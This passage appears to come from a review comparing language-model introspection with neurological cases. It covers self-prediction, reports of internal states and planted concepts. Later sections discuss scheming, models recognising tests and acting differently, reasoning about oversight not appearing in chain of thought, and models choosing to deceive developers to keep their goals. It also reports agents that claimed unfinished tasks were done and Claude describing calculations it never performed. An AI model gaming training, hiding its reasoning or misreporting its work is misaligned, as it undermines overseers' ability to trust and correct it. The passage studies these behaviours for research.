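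This effect is very large, but confidence alone may not have caused it. Kumaran and colleagues had sorted the questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining, so the difference they added may have contained a tendency to decline as well as information about whether the answer was right. GPT-4o's results avoid this problem because the researchers measured its confidence before it had the option of declining, but those results show only a correlation. Together, the two results make a reasonable case that these models use information about their own uncertainty.

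The models could also report some of this information. When they were asked to rate their confidence in words, their ratings helped to predict when they would decline to answer, but distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities did. The activations contained more information about confidence than either the ratings or the probabilities captured. A model can therefore hold information about its confidence and use it to choose whether to answer, but report only part of it.

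### Training a model to report its own workings

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026), Geiping trained models to report many internal states, most of which have no obvious connection with mistakes or damage. The main example comes from *mixture-of-experts* models, in which many layers contain a set of smaller networks called experts. For each word or piece of a word, a *router* scores the experts and activates the few with the highest scores. The study's main model had 32 experts in each such layer and used four at a time. After an ordinary exchange, Geiping might ask the model which expert in layer 17 had scored highest for the word "cat".

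Geiping calls this ability proprioception, after the human sense, because researchers can check the answer against the network's state. It might also count as *introspection*, a self-report that depends on the internal state it describes and not only on general knowledge or visible text. It is hard to show that the report depends on that state.

Every training update changes the weights and may change the routing, so labels prepared in advance can become wrong. Suppose the router sends "cat" to expert 7 when a researcher prepares the training examples, but to expert 12 after some updates. If the label is still 7, training will penalise the model for correctly reporting its current state. The model can then improve only by learning which expert usually went with the word, which requires no access to its own state. Geiping therefore took each label from the same run of the network that the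 training procedure was about to correct. The routing shifted considerably during training, and where it had shifted, the trained model mostly reported the new state.

The table shows results for some of the question types, after training on fixed questions and then on free conversation. The lookup method ignores the network's state and gives the most common answer in the training data for the same word and, where relevant, the same layer.

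| State the model had to report | Random guessing | Lookup | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked expert | 3.1% | 19.0% | 62.8% |
| Expert at another given rank | 3.1% | 8.6% | 26.5% |
| Top expert's share of the routing weight | 1.0% | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| Likeliest next word apart from the actual one | Below 0.01% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| Uncertainty about the next word | 5.6% | 21.8% | 53.8% |
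| Layer at which the prediction settled | 4.2% | 40.2% | 42.1% |

The model learned to identify the top expert but not to report how much of the routing weight that expert received. Its reports of the layer at which its prediction had settled were little better than the lookup method's. The 42% looks good only compared with random guessing. A model trained only on the top-expert question reached 70.5% overall and 62.5% on the cases where the lookup method failed.

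Even these cases do not prove that the model used information about its own routing. The router's choice depends on context, which the lookup method ignores, so the model might have learned to predict that choice from the whole text. A stricter comparison would train a second network to make the same predictions without access to the first one's activations.

Geiping tried to separate the effect of the text from that of the internal state by using near-ties between experts. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can differ slightly depending on whether a model processes a text alone or together with others. When two experts have almost equal scores, this difference can change which one wins, even though the text is the same. The trained model usually named one of the two tied experts, but it only guessed which had won. Its reports were too coarse to pass this test, in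 which the text could not help.

In another test, Geiping forced the routing to change. The models that had practised in conversation still named the expert more accurately than chance, except when a completely random expert replaced the top one. This is some evidence that the reports depend on internal activity, though forced changes also disturb the rest of the network. Izawa's adapter gives clearer evidence that reports depend on an internal state, since its three versions received exactly the same text, but it could report only one fact about a few kinds of rounding.

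### What changed when the models could report more

Geiping then compared the models' behaviour before and after training. Honesty, harmfulness and most other measures stayed about the same. The model trained on the routing questions produced fewer claims to have human attributes, such as a body to scratch, and showed slight signs of being better at recognising tests. Its score on one set of mathematics problems fell from 88.8 to 77.8, but its score on an easier set did not change.

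Being able to report the top expert would not obviously help a model solve a problem or tell the truth, so this result is weak evidence that models fail to act on what they can report. Reporting uncertainty about the next word could be more useful, because it might help a model tell which of its quiz answers are right. After a model was trained to report this uncertainty, its score on that task fell from 78.2 to 74.7, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. But nobody had trained it to use its reports for this purpose, and uncertainty about one word differs from uncertainty about a fact.

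After training, the same model reported intrusions into its activations more often but was no better at detecting them. When researchers inserted an artificial pattern, it reported an intrusion 20.6% of the time, which it had never done before training. But it also reported one 34.9% of the time when they had inserted nothing.

### A defect noted and then ignored

Some stroke patients admit that they are paralysed but seem not to care, a condition called *anosodiaphoria*. In May 2026 the psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui applied this term to language models in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*. Fukui planted contradictions between distant sections of contracts and other long documents. In one run, five copies of Claude Opus 4.7 each reviewed part of a contract before their work went into a joint report. In their private notes, the copies described how several clauses, read together, all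 favoured the same party. The report approved the work and mentioned none of the four planted contradictions.

The evidence for the comparison comes from a few selected transcripts. Fukui could not establish how often this happens, because an automated judge was right about only 17% to 50% of the cases it flagged, depending on its instructions. The notes also do not clearly show that the model had found the planted defects, because noticing that a contract is one-sided is different from noticing that two of its clauses contradict each other. Fukui uses the term to describe the behaviour and makes no claim about its cause. Even a clear case would show a failure to act on knowledge about a document, not on self-knowledge, because the defects were in the contract.

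## What language models say about themselves and what they do

People ask chatbots whether they would lie, how they reached an answer or why they recommended one hotel over another. Researchers can check a model's replies against what it does. They can also put the same model through the same situation hundreds of times, which doctors cannot do with a patient.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

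Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would behave in certain ways and measured how often they did. They tested six small and mid-sized models and three leading ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the leading ones both with and without reasoning. The nine tests covered conduct such as lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and discriminating between people. Each test had many conditions. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, in each of several academic subjects. A model did well if it predicted higher rates for the subjects where it gave in more often, even if all its predictions were too low.

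When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions barely correlated with their behaviour (0.04 on average). Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in on any subject. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. To find out whether this improvement reflected self-knowledge, the researchers asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and compared each model's behaviour with other models' predictions about themselves.

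| What the models saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Asking a model about itself therefore worked no better than asking it about AI in general. The last column slightly exaggerates the other models' success, because averaging several answers cancels some of their individual errors. A fairer comparison correlates each model's answers with its own behaviour (0.27) and with other models' behaviour (0.25). D.B., who could not recollect his own past, passed a similar check easily.

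If all models behaved alike, none of them would have much to know about itself in particular. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of a model's behaviour was its own as

share = 1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average rates of other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement error allows. If r were 0.6 and c were 0.8, the share would be about 44%. The real figure was only about 4% on a test of which subjects models find difficult, but about 97% on tests of how models behave when they work as agents under a set policy. On two such tests, models did better when asked about themselves (0.11 and 0.22) than about AI agents in general (−0.09 and 0.02). But other models' answers about themselves did about as well (0.24 and 0.21).

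Asking about the model itself clearly lowered predictions of harmful behaviour, by 15 percentage points when the models saw only a description and by 9 when they saw the exact questions. It raised predictions on the test of ability, where a high score reflects well on the model. The leading models described themselves no more accurately than the smaller ones did, although the uncertainty (−0.12 to 0.17 around a difference of 0.02) means they could still be somewhat more accurate.

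### When a model predicts itself better than others can

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reports a more favourable result with much narrower questions. The researchers asked models about a property of the answer they would give to a prompt, such as its second letter. A model that would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should reply "u", without writing out any reasoning. The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on new kinds of prompt.

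Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted its own answers 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's answers 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o correctly predicted its own answers 49.4% of the time, while Llama correctly predicted GPT-4o's answers 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted its own answers better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the results. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour did not close the gap, because its accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

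Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 of another model's answers, none of them to questions about GPT-4o itself. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. A memorised self-description would have gone out of date, as K.R.'s did. The researchers suggest that a model internally works out what it would answer and then reports the relevant property of that answer. Juskenaite and colleagues proposed something similar for patients with amnesia.

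This explanation would also account for the failures. Models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, perhaps because they cannot compose a whole story internally before they reply. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when the user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

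The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Blandfort and Pawar measured tendencies like giving in to a user. A network can compute a one-word answer in a single pass, but no single pass contains the rate at which it gives in over hundreds of conversations. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of each model's own behaviour, the models improved only on the kind of question they had practised. The training also changed their behaviour, so their answers partly described how they had behaved before it.

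### Habits that models can name

It may be easier for a model to describe a habit that it has just acquired in training. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and five colleagues fine-tuned models on narrow behaviours, such as writing code with security holes. The models could then describe what they had learned, with statements like "The code I write is insecure." That statement would be wrong for most models, so it is not a generic description.

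However, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that the models may have learned to associate unsafe code with descriptions of unsafe code long before the fine-tuning. Training them to write unsafe code could then make those descriptions more likely too, even if the descriptions do not depend on the models' habit of writing it.

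One way round this objection is to teach a model preferences so arbitrary that nothing it has read could suggest them. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues developed such a method in 2025, and Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used it to train the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen3. They invented 100 characters who each had to choose between products of one kind, and gave each character random preferences about five attributes. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might care a great deal about how noisy a washing machine is and very little about its price. The value of a product to him is

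p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅,

where the x's are the product's attributes on a scale from 0 to 1, and the p's are his preferences, from −100 to 100. The model practised choosing between two products for each character, and the researchers never told it the preferences. In separate conversations, where it could not see its earlier choices, they asked how heavily it had weighed each attribute.

After 1,000 training steps, the preferences that the researchers inferred from the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the true ones, but the preferences it reported correlated at only 0.25 with the inferred ones. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its preferences. At first, then, the model's choices reflected preferences that it could not yet report accurately.

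Smaller versions of Qwen3 learned to choose about as well but never learned to describe their choices accurately. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-weight versions even tended to contradict their choices. Size therefore seems to matter for this kind of report, although it made no clear difference in Blandfort and Pawar's tests. The models also apply these preferences on someone else's behalf, so the preferences resemble a learned rule more than a trait of the model's own.

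### Explaining a sum

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two calculations that run in parallel. But when asked how it got 95, Claude describes the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9.

1. One calculation estimates the size of the sum. Suppose it puts the answer between 88 and 97.
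2. The other works out only the last digit. Numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5.
3. The model combines the two results. Only one number from 88 to 97 ends in 5, so the answer is 95.

This route has no carrying step. Anthropic, which develops Claude, suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations but had to develop its own way of adding numbers without writing out the steps. Its explanation is therefore what an outsider would guess, as in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment. But the question "How did you work it out?" is ambiguous, because many people who ask it want a method they can follow. Anthropic's technique also captures only part of the model's computation.

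Studies of other models make it more likely that language models do not add by carrying internally. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a curve that winds round in circles as it moves forward. They propose that the models add by a method like turning the hand of a clock. If the ten digits are spaced 36 degrees apart around a dial, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding these gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5, the last digit of 15. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* also describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works with circular representations of numbers.

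Anthropic found a more troubling mismatch when it asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which the model could not easily calculate. Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. If the user had suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from that answer to find steps that would lead to it.

Training may improve such explanations. Atkinson and colleagues cite a late-2025 experiment in which Belinda Li and colleagues found that models needed fewer examples to learn to explain their own computations than to explain another model's. This suggests that a model has some advantage in learning about itself, even if the advantage does not appear without training.

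### Working out the best choice and not taking it

Some patients in the Iowa gambling experiments identified the bad decks but kept choosing from them. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap between knowledge and choice in Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized model now well behind the best. In both cases, the knowledge was about the game rather than about the patients or the model themselves.

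The game was a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines. The model faced a set of buttons with different average payoffs, which it did not know, and had 50 presses in which to earn as much as possible. A player who always presses the best button so far may never discover a better one. A standard rule deals with this by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each button's average. In one common version,

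value = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of presses and n is the number of times the player has pressed this button. Suppose that after nine presses, the player has pressed red six times for an average of 0.5, blue three times for an average of 0.4 and green not at all. Red's value is about 1.36 and blue's about 1.61. The rule gives priority to untried buttons, so the player should press green. (These numbers are invented.)

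Schmied and colleagues told the model to write out the rule, calculate the values and act on them. The model calculated the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time and the button with the highest value only 21% of the time. These two choices can differ only if the button with the highest value is untried, so the model was pressing a familiar button after calculating that it should try a new one.

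Gemma explored too little, so Maia and McClelland's defence of healthy gamblers, that they were still exploring, does not apply to it. When the researchers had Gemma try every button at the start, it performed nearly as well as the rule. It could evidently use the payoff information it had, so its failure looks more like a bias against untried options than a general inability to act on its reasoning.

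Schmied and colleagues also trained the smaller Gemma models by *reinforcement learning*, which makes actions more likely if they earn a reward. The models then chose better and tried more buttons. A bonus point for pressing an untried button raised the share they tried from 50% to 70%. This suggests that rewarding the action itself can make a model explore. But the researchers had measured the gap between calculation and choice in the larger model, so it is uncertain how far training would close it.

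### Grammar and mood

A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so researchers can measure whether it gives "The cats sleep" a higher probability than "The cats sleeps". They can also ask it which sentence is better English. Song and colleagues did both with 21 models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion weights. Both methods usually identified the grammatical sentence. But on pairs that produced some disagreement between models, the strength of a model's preference in its answers was only weakly related to the strength of the preference in its probabilities, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.25.

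The researchers then checked whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a very similar model, such as one trained in the same way from a different random starting point. The answers matched no better, and a test on predicting the next word gave the same result. The models seem to use one kind of grammatical knowledge to produce sentences and another to answer questions about them.

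Song and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Binder's experiment. Every model resembles itself more than any other model, so Llama might predict its own behavior better than GPT-4o predicts it simply because GPT-4o is so different. A near-copy of Llama would be a fairer comparison, but Binder and colleagues did not include one. However, nobody had trained Song's models to report on themselves, and the experiments on rounded weights showed that training can create a readout where none existed.

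Asking a model about its state can also change that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied eight models with 1 to 27 billion weights in ten-turn conversations. After each turn, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They compared these ratings with scores from probes, which scored the model's activations on the same four qualities. The ratings were only weakly related to the probe scores from before the question (0.02 to 0.11 on average, on a scale similar to a correlation) and more closely related to the scores from just after it (0.09 to 0.33).

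Asking the network to rate its state shifted the probe scores by about three standard deviations, and asking about the length of its last reply shifted them just as much. Scores taken after the question therefore mostly reflect the effect of asking. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction usually moved the matching rating the expected way, so the ratings do depend on the network's state. But a rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the other three in only 9 of 32 cases.

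### Planting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), the researcher controls the model's internal state, so the model's reports about it can be checked. For example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it read "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that represented bread. Lindsey then told the model that someone might insert a thought into its network, added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything.

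Claude Opus 4.1 detected the intrusion and named the concept about 20% of the time when the pattern was added at the most effective strength and place in the network. It had to report the intrusion before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own words. Unlike Geiping's model, it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an intrusion. The patterns did not make it say yes to unrelated questions, so they were not simply making it say yes to everything.

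In most of Lindsey's trials, the model did not correctly report the inserted concept, but some of these failures suggest something like implicit awareness. When Lindsey inserted the pattern for "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept influenced the reply even though the model denied detecting it.

Lindsey also tested whether a model uses its earlier states without being told to look for them. When Lindsey put the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's answer and asked about it, the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the pattern for bread into the activations before the answer, the model accepted the word as intended and explained it. This resembles choice blindness, but here the model's judgement depended on its earlier internal state, since changing that state changed whether the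 model accepted the word as intended.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines how detection works in Gemma 3 27B, using patterns for 500 concepts. The researchers found features, which they call gates, that make the model answer "no" by default. An inserted pattern activates many features in earlier layers. Each gives weak evidence of something unusual, and together they suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. But when they also started the model's answer with a claim to have noticed a thought, it named the concept 46.2% of the time, compared with 57.7% before the reset. Most of the information about the concept was still available, even though the model rarely reported noticing anything.

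The default "no" seems to come from training that teaches models to prefer one answer to another. Before this training, the model reported intrusions about equally often whether or not there were any. Reducing the model's general tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower strength, with false alarms in 7.3% of trials. A small trained addition to the activations raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points, with no false alarms. A low score may therefore reflect a model's reluctance to say yes, and critics made the same argument about numbsense.

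It is unclear how much these detections show. In Mistral-22B, a critic found that inserted patterns pushed the model towards "yes" about as strongly on absurd questions, such as whether 1 + 1 = 3, as on the question of whether a pattern had been inserted. But the critic also found that the model could detect insertions better than chance in a task without yes-or-no answers. In Gemma, two exactly opposite patterns could both trigger detection, which one simple push towards "yes" cannot explain. These models do seem to respond to something unusual in their own activity, though only under conditions that never occur in ordinary use.

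### Whether report and decision share their workings

Whether a model's reports about itself match its behavior does not show how it produces either. It might describe its preferences correctly because the same information guides its choices and its reports, or because it learned a correct description separately. With patients, researchers have to infer the internal arrangement from the abilities an injury spares, so their inferences are open to Chater's objection. In a network, they can measure which parts contribute to a choice and which to a report, then switch those parts on or off. Atkinson's experiment is therefore the most direct test of a dissociation between choices and reports.

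Atkinson and colleagues started their four-step test with the two versions of Qwen3 that chose well for their characters, the early one, whose reports were poor, and the later one, whose reports were good.

1. They added a small adapter to each version and trained it to choose for one new character, using the same examples for both. They made 32 such pairs. All the adapters chose well, but only those on the later version led to accurate reports.
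2. They gradually turned each adapter up from zero and estimated how much each part of it contributed to the model's choices.
3. They did the same for its reports.
4. They compared the two patterns of contributions, with a score of 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones.

The average score was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. In both groups, reports depended most on layer 38 of the network's 64 layers. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the others.

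To check that these parts produced the adapter's effect, the researchers kept only the ones that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest of the adapter and tested each model on the other task. The models with accurate self-reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

A network processes its layers in order, so preferences stored in a late layer may become available only after the steps that prepare a report. Atkinson and colleagues support this idea with an experiment on a smaller Qwen3 model. It reported its preferences poorly after they trained all 40 layers, but markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. On this account, the models that reported poorly stored the information where their reports could not use it, rather than lacking it or holding a rival version. Fotopoulou's group proposed a similar explanation for anosognosia.

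The scores overlap too much to judge an individual model, and a low score does not show that a report is inaccurate. An adapter might also produce accurate reports by a separate route, in which case the reports would be confabulations that happen to be right. In the main comparison, every model that reported accurately was built on the version that had trained for longer, so the score may partly reflect another effect of extra training. The early version provides only half of a double dissociation: it chooses according to preferences that it cannot state, but the experiment did not produce a model that states a character's preferences correctly and does not follow them when it chooses.

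## Which features of the human cases carry over to trained networks

A model that knew about its training but did not act on that knowledge would resemble the man who said he was not supposed to cut the string but kept cutting. How much we can learn about a trained network from his case depends on which features of the human cases the network shares.

| Feature | In people | In language models | Does it carry over? |
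|---|---|---|---|
| Information is present but missing from reports | JA pointed to touches he could not feel | Activations revealed how far a model's weights had been rounded, but its answers did not | Yes |
| Fluent explanation without access to the cause | P.S. explained the shovel by the chicken claw | Claude described carrying a 1, a step it had not used | Yes |
| Self-description drawn from general knowledge | People explained their judgements much as outsiders did | Models predicted themselves no better than they predicted AI agents in general | Often |
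| Self-description that is out of date | K.R. described herself as she was before her illness | After more training, some models' predictions partly fitted their old behaviour | Sometimes |
| Damage has broken a link | Stroke patients lost an awareness they once had | Most models never had the link | No |
| The body supplies constant feedback | The brain checks movements against signals from the limbs | A model can reread its text but does not sense its weights | Only loosely |
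| Speech and movement use separate channels | A split-brain patient's left hand acted on a picture he could not name | Reports and actions both consist of text | No |
| Words for inner states come from experience as well as from others | Children learn "tired" while they are sometimes tired | Models learn such words from human writing | No |
| Training can quickly add a missing readout | Little evidence | A few hundred training steps were enough | No |

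Out-of-date self-description is the least certain of the similarities, because GPT-4o's predictions about itself partly reflected its changed behaviour, unlike K.R.'s self-ratings. A model's self-description is probably more likely to be out of date when the model recalls a stored fact, such as its own name, than when it can work out what it would answer.

### Damage and missing links

A stroke patient who denies his paralysis could once tell whether his arm had moved, but most language models never had the corresponding ability. Their closest human parallels are KS, who grew up without proprioception, and R.J., who probably grew up without normal episodic memory. Both had their whole lives to learn to compensate, so their cases do not show what happens when an adult suddenly loses such an ability. A network trained without some internal link may also have learned to compensate for its absence.

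*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) compares people who have *aphasia*, a loss of language after brain damage, with a model whose architecture lacks a particular processing stage. It uses the missing stage to predict which errors the model and the patients should share. This method needs only one model and enough clinical data, whereas a double dissociation needs two opposite cases. It would be hard to apply to self-knowledge, because we can't tell from a model's architecture which links its training has formed. For example, the models with rounded weights kept almost the same architecture when they learned to report their bit-width.

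Researchers can also damage a working network and compare its errors with those of patients. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) argues that 150 years of clinical observation can guide this comparison without a complete theory of the mind. If disabling a component produces the same errors as damage to a particular brain region, that is evidence that the two perform related computations. Results so far conflict. According to *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), one group damaged models' layers and reproduced individual patients' errors in naming pictures, while another found that damaged models' errors did not really resemble aphasia. Even a close match would be only moderate evidence, since different mechanisms can fail in the same way.

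Because a readout is easy to add, a finding that a model cannot report or use some fact about itself may stop being true after the model's next round of training. However, the new ability may be as narrow as the one that Izawa and colleagues trained.

### Reports and actions in the same text

A language model uses the same process, producing one piece of text after another, to answer a question about itself, recommend a hotel or send a command to another program. A mismatch between its reports and its actions must therefore arise earlier, from differences in the information it uses for each request. For example, in Atkinson's models that reported poorly, choices and reports depended most on different layers.

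Having a single output also lets a model connect self-knowledge to action. Once it has written down a fact, that fact becomes part of the text it uses to work out what to write next. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to thinking out loud, where spoken steps feed back into a person's reasoning. Researchers call such written steps a *chain of thought*. A written fact can affect the model's choice but does not always do so, since Gemma often calculated the right button and then pressed another.

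A chain of thought may also leave out something that affected the choice. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses experiments in which researchers put a misleading hint into a question, and models followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. In other experiments, researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors into it, and the answer often stayed the same. So information can guide an action and be missing from the report, even when the action and the report are a few lines apart in the same text.

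A counterpart to bodily feedback is harder to find. A model that works as an *agent*, carrying out tasks with other programs, can get the results of its commands, but only if it checks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that reported tasks as finished when the system's state showed otherwise. This resembles a stroke patient's claim to have grabbed the doctor's hand, except that the agents had apparently never compared their reports with the results. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that people make many such checks from habit, whereas designers have to build them into agents. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) suggests having a model forecast where its reasoning is leading and compare the forecast with its actual decision, which would be close to the brain's proposed comparator.

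Models' self-reports also call for caution because of how models learn to describe themselves. Šekrst and Geld cite evidence that models acquire the language of self-description through training and do not read it off their internal states. They count a self-report as evidence about a state only if the state caused the report and the report is about that state. Suppose a model has learned to write "I'm not certain" whenever someone asks a medical question. The sentence may be true, but it is not evidence of how certain the model is about a particular answer. People also borrow explanations from others, as the stockings shoppers may have done. But some human self-reports, such as complaints of a headache, have a long record of being accurate, and most of what models write about themselves has no such record.

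### From brain damage to knowledge of training

Someone who argues that a model may know it is in training without exploiting the fact relies on the following premises.

1. The model can correctly state that developers train it, and roughly how.
2. A system can state a fact about itself without that fact affecting its choices.
3. Exploiting the fact takes more than stating it. The model would also have to recognise when it is in training and adjust its answers to influence the outcome.
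4. Nothing in the model's training has connected the fact to its choices in this way.

The first premise is true of many chatbots, and the human cases support the second. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical look at research on deceptive AI, makes a distinction that supports the third: a model may know how people evaluate language models in general without being able to use that knowledge when someone is evaluating it. These three premises show only that the knowledge may go unused. Concluding that a particular model does not use it also requires the last premise, which evidence from human patients cannot support.

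The human cases also do not show that such a split is likely. The gamblers and the man with the string had brain damage, and most people act on what they know more consistently than they did. If a model resembled a healthy person, we would expect the facts it can state to affect its choices much of the time. Healthy people also have lapses, but we cannot infer from their rate of goal neglect in one fast, unfamiliar task how often a network fails to use a fact about its training. To estimate that, researchers would have to take many facts that a model can state and measure how often each one changes the choices it should affect.

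A model may also fail to exploit its training because it has nothing to gain. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines what would lead a model to *scheme*, meaning to game its training in order to gain power later. Besides knowing about the training process, the model would need to care about what happens after the current training task and seek high scores as a means to power. A model that lacked these goals would behave in training just like one whose knowledge could not affect its choices. But a change of goals could be enough to make the first model exploit its training, because its knowledge can already affect its choices.

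In discussing how models reason about other people's beliefs, Van Duijn and colleagues offer three explanations for gaps between what models know and what they do. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it unless prompted, or the information may be in the network but not connected to its choice of action. Prompting a model to consider those beliefs explicitly often helps, which suggests that some models have an ability they do not use by default. The researchers propose testing whether the information affects a model's choices by changing it inside the network while the model plays a game that depends on it. They knew of no such experiment, but a similar one could test whether a model uses what it knows about its training.

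Redwood Research's *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers* distinguishes models that game the training process from models that eventually act to gain long-term power over their developers. A model could seek such power without ever having gamed its training.

### Stated facts that change what a model does

Training a model on statements of fact can change how it acts. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 and LLaMA-1, both now out of date, on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one that always answers in German. The models could then behave as described without being trained on examples of the behaviour. This worked only when the training data included many rewordings of each description, and larger models did better.

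In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) gave a much newer model documents about an invented family of models that add a symbol to their answers in certain situations. The model began to follow this rule and discussed it at length in its chain of thought. After further training, it added the symbol more often on most tests when a prompt identified it as a member of the family. This suggests it followed the rule partly because it took the description to apply to itself.

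In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of stories and articles about AI in general. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only the training text about AI systems. For two of the models, invented documents made up about 1% of the training text. The researchers then gave each model situations where it had to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving its developers to preserve its own goals.

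| What the model read about AI | Harmful choices in situations like those in the documents | Harmful choices in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| The usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The differences partly survived the further training that turns a network into a chatbot. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on accounts of well-behaved AI made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the usual amount of text about AI. But the model trained on extra accounts of bad behaviour now also did better than the usual one, so the effect of such accounts can change as training continues.

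OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found a narrower effect. OpenAI's researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on the same kind of documents, then trained it to reason. On the questions Tice and colleagues used, the documents shifted the model's choices in the expected direction, though less strongly. In more realistic conversations, documents about good and bad behaviour mostly had similar effects, and on tasks for agents neither kind made a clear difference overall.

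These experiments show that descriptions can affect a model's choices, but not that models generally act on facts about themselves. The documents described what AI systems chose and why, so a model could have learned the pattern of choices without treating it as a fact about itself. Also, unlike a rule such as "this chatbot answers in German", the fact that a model is in training does not imply any particular action. To exploit that fact, the model would have to work out what follows from it.

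Written reasoning can help with that step, though unreliably. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested models on a problem in which competing businesses choose where to locate. Depending on its instructions, GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy in 19% to 33% of cases, but it carried it out in only one of 135. GPT-5-mini did better. With one way of structuring its reasoning, it described the right strategy in 25.9% of cases and carried out the right strategy equally often. The paper counts this as closing the gap, but it also reports a gap in 14.8% of cases, apparently those in which the model described the right strategy and did not follow it. If so, because the two totals are equal, the model must also have acted correctly after a wrong description in 14.8% of cases.

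Research on whether models recognise tests provides more direct evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that probes could distinguish test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance in all six models studied. But at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test questions showed no sign that the model had recognised a test. The probe's classification of a question hardly predicted whether the reply mentioned a test. The probes may have responded partly to the style of the questions, so their success does not prove that the models recognised a test. According to Donnelly and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests much more often than its predecessor when asked afterwards, but mentioned them less often unprompted. OpenAI warns that reasoning about training or oversight may not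 stay visible in a model's chain of thought.

Some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested or trained, although Heidari and colleagues call the evidence mixed. In some experiments, recognising a test made models act more safely, while in others it had little effect. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that the direction of the change depends on what the model's reasoning identifies as the test's purpose. In cases where researchers altered that reasoning and the behaviour changed, the information must have been able to affect the model's choices, so we can't assume that those models' knowledge of their situation goes unused.

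### Do neurological terms fit?

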